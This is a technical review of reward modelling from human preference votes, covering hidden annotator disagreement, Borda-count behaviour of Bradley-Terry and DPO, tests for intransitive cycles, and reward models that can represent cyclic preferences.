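With more than two responses, Bradley-Terry training ranks them by their total wins if people compare every pair equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds with hidden context too, and they identify the ranking with the Borda count, an old voting rule that can overturn a majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

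| Pair | True vote share | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so the reward model scores B higher, even though most annotators prefer A to B. A calibration check would catch only part of the model's error. If the two pairs involving C fall into the same bin, their errors cancel, because the predictions and the true shares both average 0.80. The error on A and B would still show, because the model predicts that A is preferred 42% of the time and the true share is 60%.

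*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to DPO, which also follows the Borda count, and shows that nobody can learn the average reward across users from anonymous preferences. In the Pell Grant example, the votes would be the same whether the 20% preferred their choice by 1 unit of reward or by 100.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response. On Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, their method detected that two criteria were mixed, without being told which criterion each annotator used. Penalising responses with widely spread scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer jailbroken responses, which a chatbot gives when a user has tricked it into ignoring its safety training. Their framework treats a single judge's random errors the same way as differences in criteria,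 so a wide spread doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree.

### Divided populations and uncertain judges

That ambiguity is in the data and no training method can remove it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe each pair with three quantities: the overall preference, the disagreement that persists between annotators, and the fraction of responses that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it. They assume that people forced to choose without a preference pick at random. Three very different populations then produce the same votes:

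| Population | Vote share for A | Same annotator's two votes differ | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 0.70 | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A on 70% of occasions | 0.70 | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% have no preference | 0.70 | 30% | 60% |

A population of annotators may be divided, inconsistent, or mostly without a preference. In the worst case, no test based on single anonymous votes can do better than a coin flip at telling two such populations apart, however many votes it uses. Saravanan and colleagues point out that a developer might want to respond to each one differently, by personalising the model for the divided population, averaging out the noise for the inconsistent one, and asking users what they want when most have no preference.

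Repeated votes settle how much of the disagreement persists. Code a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1, and let τ be the variance between annotators' own long-run averages. Then

τ = 2 × (disagreement between two annotators − disagreement between one annotator's two votes).

Two different annotators disagree 42% of the time in all three populations, so τ is 0.84, 0 and 0.24. Repeats alone don't show whether an annotator who wavers has a weak preference or none. Offering "no preference" as an answer does show this, but it can't distinguish the divided population from the inconsistent one. Identifying all three quantities requires both repeats and the "no preference" option.

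The formula assumes that an annotator's two votes are independent apart from their stable tastes. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are, which would inflate τ. The check also needs many votes to assess a single pair. In simulations where the three cases differed clearly, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary votes per pair plus up to 64 repeats and 64 votes with the extra option. A developer who wants only the average τ over many pairs needs far fewer votes on each.

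Knowing which votes came from the same person helps even without repeats. Three populations could each split evenly on every pair among responses A, B and C, so their anonymous votes would look the same. They would still differ in what fraction of the annotators who choose A over B also choose B over C. That fraction is 100% if half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. It is 33% if all six rankings are equally common, and 50% if people have no preferences and flip a coin for each pair.

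Asking each annotator to rank three responses provides the same links. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) restates a theorem that pairwise preferences cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses work by Chidambaram and colleagues on the same problem and mentions feedback with three possible answers as another remedy.

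### Ensembles that match the vote shares

Since the true groups cannot be recovered, Halpern and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept any set of reward functions that reproduces the votes. Each function has a weight and its own ranking of the responses. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the fraction of annotators who do. It is ε-calibrated if the average squared difference between that weight and that fraction is at most ε.

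One function per annotator would be perfectly calibrated but useless in practice. Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the average squared error within ε, regardless of how many annotators there are. If k annotators are drawn at random and their reward functions get equal weight, the expected squared error on a pair with vote share p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 functions must therefore achieve an average of 0.01 or less. No efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP, even with one prompt and exact knowledge of every vote share. The paper's practical method adds one reward model at a time, training each to correct the previous ones' errors, and then readjusts the weights.

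They built sets of eight reward models from an 8-billion-parameter language model on the MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM datasets. PersonalLLM's "votes" come from AI models' scores, not from people. On held-out prompts, two to four reward models were often enough to beat the best possible single reward function, and gains tapered off at around six. The reward models within a set also ranked new responses differently from one another, though they differed least on Reddit TL;DR.

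The baseline is weaker than it sounds because its single reward function is deterministic, so it puts all its weight on the majority's choice. On a pair with a vote share of 0.7, its squared error is 0.09, and no deterministic function can do better. A single Bradley-Terry model that predicts 0.7 has an error of zero. The experiment therefore does not show that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than one ordinary reward model whose score gaps are read as probabilities.

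The ensemble adds a set of consistent viewpoints. A developer can train a separate language model on each, and offer users several answers or let them choose. But the votes do not guarantee that real people hold these viewpoints. Two camps of annotators produce the same vote shares as six equally common rankings, so an ensemble fitted to either could contain the viewpoints of the other.

### Variances for responses and scales for annotators

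Fang and colleagues instead give each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. Votes alone don't determine the scale of r and s, just as they can't separate a score gap from the noise, so Fang and colleagues add two labels per response, for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.50. On a normal curve, the low threshold is then one standard deviation below the mean and the high one is at the mean, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.

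Adding the threshold labels improved both accuracy and probabilities in most comparisons. With HelpSteer3 as training data, one version had a Brier score of 0.246 on the human votes, against 0.267 for Bradley-Terry trained on vote shares and 0.264 for the same kind of model without the labels. But its standard deviations probably don't measure human disagreement. The labels came from an existing reward model or an AI judge, which gave each response one score. Those scores can set a scale, but they contain no information about how much people differ.

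The effect of missed disagreement may depend on how the reward model is used. Fang and colleagues compared reward models trained on MultiPref's vote shares with ones trained on its majority labels. The two performed alike when picking the best of n responses, but in reinforcement learning the majority-label model soon led to worse responses, as judged by a stronger reward model. This fits the argument that best-of-n needs only the ranking while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between rewards, although the two models' rankings were not identical.

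Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts for the annotator instead of the response. People use a 100-point scale differently, so PEBS converts the reward model's score r into a predicted rating for annotator j with a personal slope and offset:

rating = slope(j) × r + offset(j).

An estimate based on a few ratings is unreliable, so each annotator's estimate is moved towards the average for all annotators. The weight on the annotator's own estimate is T / (T + V), where T is the variance between annotators and V is the sampling variance of that estimate. If T and V are equal, the result is halfway between the annotator's estimate and the average.

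On PRISM, with 1,394 annotators, fitting a separate slope and offset for each annotator reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.6%, compared with using one slope and offset for everyone. On PluriHarms the reduction was 9.7%. Accuracy on pairs did not change, because a positive slope preserves each annotator's ranking. On MultiPref, which has preferences instead of continuous ratings, the gain was only 0.5%.

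Most of this improvement is irrelevant to a check on pairwise votes. Personal offsets alone gave a 7.5% reduction on PRISM, but an offset cancels when one person compares two responses. Only the slope affects the predicted vote, and adding it contributed about one more point. Log loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, but the median change was near zero, so a minority of pairs accounts for the gain.

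The slopes give some evidence about the kind of disagreement in PRISM. An annotator who tended to prefer responses that the shared reward model scored lower would have a negative slope, and Raj found only one such annotator after the adjustment. Annotators could still fall into opposed camps on particular topics, because each slope averages over everything a person rated and the adjustment pulls unusual slopes towards the average. That pull also made predictions for 28% of annotators worse than they would have been with the common scale. The method needs about five ratings per person before it helps, and demographic data can't replace those ratings. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender was reliably related to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

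## Whether the check reveals intransitive preferences

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with 60% of the votes. A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot match all three majorities, yet it can still score perfectly on a calibration check. Detecting the cycle requires votes on all three pairs for the same prompt, which most preference datasets don't have.

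### Degrees of transitivity

Vote shares can depart from the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle, so psychologists distinguish several degrees of stochastic transitivity. Each condition applies when at least half of annotators prefer A to B and at least half prefer B to C. The last column shows what each condition implies when those shares are 0.70 and 0.60:

| Condition | Requirement for the share preferring A to C | Example |
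|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least one half | 0.50 or more |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of the other two shares | 0.60 or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the other two shares | 0.70 or more |
| Bradley-Terry model | The odds multiply | Exactly 0.78 |

Each condition implies the ones above it. A share of 0.65 would violate strong transitivity and the Bradley-Terry model, but a single ranking would still predict every majority, because only a share below one half creates a cycle.

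Strong transitivity holds for any model that converts score gaps to probabilities with an increasing curve, because when A scores above B and B above C, the gap from A to C is at least as large as the gap from A to B or from B to C. A violation therefore rules out every such model, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V.

### A cycle with no calibration error

In the 60% cycle, each response wins an average of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 of its two comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit matches these totals by giving all three responses the same score, so it predicts 0.5 for every pair. When the order within each pair is random, the first response's true win rate is 0.6 in half the pairs and 0.4 in the other half. The first response therefore wins 0.5 of the time overall, and the ECE is zero even though every prediction is wrong by 0.1.

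The Brier score is 0.25. Predicting the true shares would score 0.24, but a developer doesn't know them. The noise-corrected squared error, which needs two votes per pair, would average 0.01 instead of zero. Its standard deviation for a single pair is 0.25, so detecting the error with 80% power would take about 4,900 such pairs. Even detecting the error would not show that a cycle caused it.

Some cycles do show up in a calibration check. Suppose 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first, C second and B third:

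| Pair | True share | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| A over C | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| C over B | 0.40 | 0.57 |

If every prompt followed this pattern, the reliability diagram would show errors of 0.17. But suppose the cycle runs the other way on half of the prompts, with shares of 0.465 for A over B and 0.735 for both A over C and C over B. The model fits the same scores to both kinds of prompt, so its errors cancel and the ECE is zero again. The check therefore detects cycles only if one direction is more common than the other among prompts with similar scores.

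### Testing the sum around the loop

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the 60% cycle, each log-odds is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so the sum is 1.216.

With n independent votes on a pair, the estimated log-odds has a variance of about 1/(n × 0.6 × 0.4) = 4.17/n. The sum of three has a variance of 12.5/n. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect the cycle 80% of the time, the true sum must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero:

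n = 2.80² × 12.5 / 1.216² ≈ 66 votes per pair.

Testing one prompt for a cycle takes about 200 votes, and Mosteller's goodness-of-fit test needs about the same number. Detecting a 70% cycle takes about 17 votes per pair, and detecting a 55% cycle takes about 260 per pair. HelpSteer2's panels of three to five annotators would be far too small to test a single prompt even if they had compared the right pairs.

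### Counting circular triads

The oldest test for cycles uses only the direction of each majority. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed in 1940 to count circular triads, which are sets of three items where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With k items and no ties, the count follows from the number of rivals w that each item beats:

circular triads = k(k−1)(k−2)/6 − Σ w(w−1)/2.

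Four responses form 4 triads. If the responses beat 2, 2, 1 and 1 rivals, 2 of those triads are transitive and the other 2 are circular. The count needs a chance baseline, because coin flips would make a quarter of all triads circular on average.

Counting only which item wins each pair discards most of the information in the votes. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with 60% probability. If three people vote on each pair, the majority votes form a cycle 32% of the time, hardly more than the 25% expected from coin flips. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, measured this weakness by planting two cycles among the 4,060 triads in simulations with 30 items and ten comparisons per pair. At a 5% false alarm rate, the Kendall–Smith count detected the departure from transitivity 7.8% of the time. A version that also used the size of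 the differences detected it 49.6% of the time, and their own test 81.8%.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Singh and Davidov's test is for comparisons with a numerical outcome, such as the margin of victory in a game. It splits the average margins into a linear part, which a single score per item can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which no scores can reproduce. The two parts are orthogonal, so changing one leaves the other unchanged.

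An example in the companion paper by Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, shows why a cyclic part need not produce a cycle. In the linear part, A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1 and A leads C by 2. A cyclic part of size β adds β to each of the first two margins and subtracts β from the third:

| β | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
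|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Single scores fit exactly |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 | Strongly transitive |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Weakly transitive |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | −1 | A cycle |

The preferences become circular only when β exceeds 2, which is twice the linear margin between neighbours. For votes, log-odds replace margins, and the cyclic part is one third of their sum around the loop. The 60% cycle has a cyclic part of 0.405 and no linear part.

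The test statistic adds up the squared residuals from the best-fitting scores:

R = Σ n × (average margin − fitted difference)²,

where n is the number of comparisons of each pair. With three items and equal n, R averages 3nβ² apart from the contribution of noise, whatever the linear part is. A large R therefore shows that single scores do not fit, but not that preferences are circular. A developer who rejects the model still has to check whether the majorities themselves form a circle.

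Like Mosteller's test, this test needs a closed loop in the comparison graph. Without a loop, all residuals are zero, and Singh and Davidov prove that the test has no power.

Detection also depends on how comparisons are distributed over the graph. In one simulation, a cycle lay among pairs compared 20 times each, while most other pairs had two or three comparisons. The full statistic detected the cycle 10.7% of the time, but a version restricted to the heavily compared pairs detected it 68.9% of the time. A developer looking for cycles should therefore collect many votes on a few complete triads rather than spread them thinly across many triads.

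Singh and Davidov applied the test to nine seasons of the National Basketball Association, each with 30 teams. It rejected the linear model in every season, with a p-value of 0.045 for 2023–24 and below 0.001 for the others. This is good evidence that one fixed score per team does not describe the results, but weaker evidence for cycles, because injuries, trades and home advantage can also make a fixed score fail.

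They then searched for the teams responsible and found 12 in 2023–24. In looking for cycles, they counted a drawn series as a win for either side. NBA teams meet only two to four times in a regular season, so chance alone would produce many apparent cycles. Teams flagged in one season were flagged again in the next 51% of the time, compared with 39% for the others, and the flagged set did not reliably predict where the model would fail a year later.

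Singh and Davidov sketch a version for votes instead of margins that compares observed vote shares with Bradley-Terry predictions. It works in preliminary experiments, but they consider it an open problem to find a more powerful test designed for binary outcomes.

### Most training data cannot contain a cycle

Khorasani and colleagues checked how often the comparisons in two widely used datasets form a closed loop, counting the rows without ties that they kept for training:

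| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 6,765 | 22,756 |
| Prompts with one distinct pair | 6,764 | 22,112 |
| Prompts with several distinct pairs | 1 | 644 |
| Prompts with a loop of different pairs | 0 | 1 |

In this audit, a loop is a set of comparisons that forms a ring, such as A with B, B with C and C with A, whether or not the preferences were circular. Votes can be intransitive only where there is such a loop. Even among the 644 HelpSteer3 prompts with several pairs, nearly all lack one because their pairs form chains, stars or separate pieces.

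These datasets therefore say almost nothing about whether human preferences among responses to the same prompt are transitive.

Other datasets define preference in a way that rules out cycles. SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts, counts one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. Each comment has a single score, so these preferences can't form a cycle, even if the readers' own preferences do.

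### Do people have circular preferences?

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. It used a series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning than the one before. A person might compare neighbouring gambles by prize, because their chances look almost the same, but compare the first and last by chance. They would then prefer each gamble to the next one and the last gamble to the first. Some participants repeatedly chose in roughly this way, but Tversky had selected them because an earlier session suggested that they would, so the experiment shows that such patterns can occur but not that they are common.

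In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that violations of weak stochastic transitivity don't prove that anyone ever held an intransitive preference, because a person may have different transitive rankings on different occasions. They reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with such a mixture of rankings.

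One test for circular preferences adds up the vote shares for "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any ranking of the three items agrees with either one or two of these statements, so in a mixture of rankings the shares must add up to between 1 and 2. If each share is 60%, the total is 1.8, which doesn't require anyone to have circular preferences. If each is 70%, the total is 2.1, so at least some choices must come from something other than a transitive ranking.

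The same argument applies to different people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the idea that voting can turn consistent rankings into a cycle to the thirteenth-century writer Ramon Llull. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox. If equal thirds of a population rank three responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each majority is exactly 60% if 80% of annotators divide evenly among these rankings and the other 20% divide evenly among the reversed ones.

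A single-score reward model fails in the same way whether a preference cycle comes from individuals or from combining groups, but the remedy differs. Scoring each group separately would reproduce a cycle that comes from combining groups (a Condorcet cycle), but if individuals themselves have circular preferences, even a single-score model trained on one person would fail.

Asking annotators to rank all three responses makes a Condorcet cycle much easier to detect. If the three responses have equal Bradley-Terry scores, half of the rankings should agree with two of the three pairwise preferences in the cycle. In the population just described, 80% do. Distinguishing 80% from 50% with 80% power takes about 20 annotators, or 60 pairwise judgments instead of 200.

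Real human choices can also look orderly. In the survey of Vienna students that Cattelan reviews, none of the 20 triads in the majority choices among six universities is circular. Among students who expressed a preference, the order is London, Paris, St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan and Stockholm. One triad violates moderate transitivity: 51.8% prefer St. Gallen to Barcelona and 55.9% prefer Barcelona to Milan, but only 50.9% prefer St. Gallen to Milan. That is 0.9 percentage points below the smaller of the other two figures, well within the sampling error of about 3 points.

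Studies of choices among universities and gambles are a poor guide to preferences among AI responses, which can differ in accuracy, length, tone and caution all at once. An annotator might overlook small differences in accuracy and choose the clearer response, but choose the more accurate one when the difference is obvious. Tversky's participants similarly chose gambles by prize when the chances of winning were close, and by chance when they were far apart. Cycles in human preferences among AI responses are therefore plausible, but the HelpSteer datasets can't show how often they occur. The Chatbot Arena results of Makur and Singh can't either, because they show a poor fit rather than a cycle.

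### Cycles in the verdicts of language models

Evidence about AI judges is easier to collect because researchers can ask a language model for as many comparisons as they like. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three older models on long answers to the same question. GPT-4o's verdicts violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. Deciding every comparison by coin flip would make 25% of all triads circular. The paper treats a triad as untestable if B wins both of the first two comparisons, A–B and B–C, because the third comparison cannot then complete a cycle. Leaving those triads out would raise the coin-flip rate to one third.

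These rates do not estimate human intransitivity, despite the paper's 1.3 million human preference labels. About 70% of the sample used to evaluate the judges came from SHP-2, whose labels cannot be circular.

Position bias can produce such cycles without any circular preference. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer and sees the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, the layout in the paper's illustration. It picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. If the last pair appears as A–C instead, the same judge picks A over C, and its choices are transitive. The measured rate of cycles could be 100% or 0% depending on the layout.

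Jahan and colleagues also swapped the order of the answers. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 0.5 points, while Gemini's fell by 2.0 and Llama's by 1.7. The model with the fewest violations also had the smallest change in accuracy, though three models are too few to establish a link. Accuracy can also stay the same despite position bias, because a swap may correct as many verdicts as it makes wrong.

Chawla and colleagues controlled for order more carefully. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels.

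They measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, averaged over all triads. To allow for chance, they fitted an increasing curve that predicts each choice from the difference between the two items' average win rates, then simulated choices from that curve. Violations were significantly larger than in the simulations for nearly every model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

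The violations persisted when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, but holding the order fixed does not remove a bias towards the first position. It can even create violations, because an item comes first against some rivals and not others. Pooling the two orders equally removes the effect of a constant bias, because the average share still rises with the score gap. The pooled data also showed violations, so a constant position bias cannot explain them, though one that varies from pair to pair might.

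Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several rankings, as a divided electorate does. Their statistical model draws one of up to five sets of scores, then chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with some random guessing. It often predicted held-out pairs better than a model with a single set of scores. For instance, in the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about cities, Denver ranked 41st in the dominant component but third in two others, which had a combined weight of 41%.

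Mixed rankings cannot fully explain the violations of strong transitivity, because some models showed them even though the fit found only one ranking. With wording and order fixed, OLMo 3 7B had an average shortfall 0.077 above the chance level in the half-life task, and Gemma 4 31B had one 0.033 above it in the self-driving car task. Both models had a single component. Chawla and colleagues note that correlated noise could look like several rankings, and that no evidence outside the choice data has yet confirmed the components.

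### Models that can represent cycles

If cycles matter, a developer could replace the single score with something richer. The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced, represents each response as a list of numbers. In the simplest version, a response has two coordinates (x, y), and the log-odds that people prefer A to B are

x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B).

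Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as it should. The result is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. Three arrows of length 0.68 at 0°, 120° and 240° therefore give log-odds of 0.405 for A over B, B over C and C over A, which is the 60% cycle. If every response has y = 1, the formula reduces to x(A) − x(B), the Bradley-Terry model.

With enough coordinates, the model can reproduce any table of pairwise log-odds, so a good fit does not show that the votes contain cycles. The model processes each response only once, whereas a model that reads two responses together has to process every pair.

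Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that the two-coordinate version has trouble with a response that beats every member of a cycle. An arrow beats only the arrows within the next 180°, and three arrows spread around the circle never fit into that half. Their hybrid reward-cyclic model adds an ordinary score:

log-odds = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term.

A sufficiently high score r lets one response beat all the others while the cyclic term handles the circle among them.

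Both papers show that their models learn cycles from data built to contain them. In one test, Huang and colleagues used UltraFeedback's ratings on several criteria to construct a cycle among three responses, then added a fourth response that beat them all. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the dominant response, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model learned to recognise the dominant response faster than a four-coordinate General Preference Model, and the two-coordinate version never learned the cycle. These results show only that the models can represent cycles. Both papers cite earlier work, including Tversky's experiment, for the claim that human preferences are circular.

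The gains on standard benchmarks are small. These are average accuracies on RewardBench 2, with the better of two sizes shown for each of the newer models:

| Underlying language model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

RewardBench 2 cannot show that the gains come from cycles, because its labels contain none. They mark each response as correct or incorrect, and every correct response should beat every incorrect one, which a single score per response can represent perfectly. The original RewardBench, on which the General Preference Model also beat Bradley-Terry, compares a chosen response with a rejected one, so its labels can't contain a cycle either.

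Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid model's results in the Ties category, where each question has several correct answers. With the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 73.53% to 74.51%, or from 75 to 76 of the 102 questions.

Other results also point to more flexible fitting. The hybrid model separates ranking from cycles only if the coordinates in its cyclic term average zero. In a trained two-coordinate model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic term may have captured part of the ranking. The constraint on the length of the arrows was meant to help keep the two parts separate. Removing it raised the larger hybrid model's accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter language model from 70.67% to 71.25%, the best result of any version with that language model.

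A convincing test would use triads of responses with enough human votes to establish which triads form cycles. Researchers could train the hybrid model and an equally flexible single-score model on other prompts, then compare their predictions on these triads. If the hybrid model had learned real cycles, it should outperform the single-score model mainly on triads where the log-odds around the loop clearly don't cancel. An equal advantage on transitive triads would suggest that the extra coordinates merely helped it rank responses.
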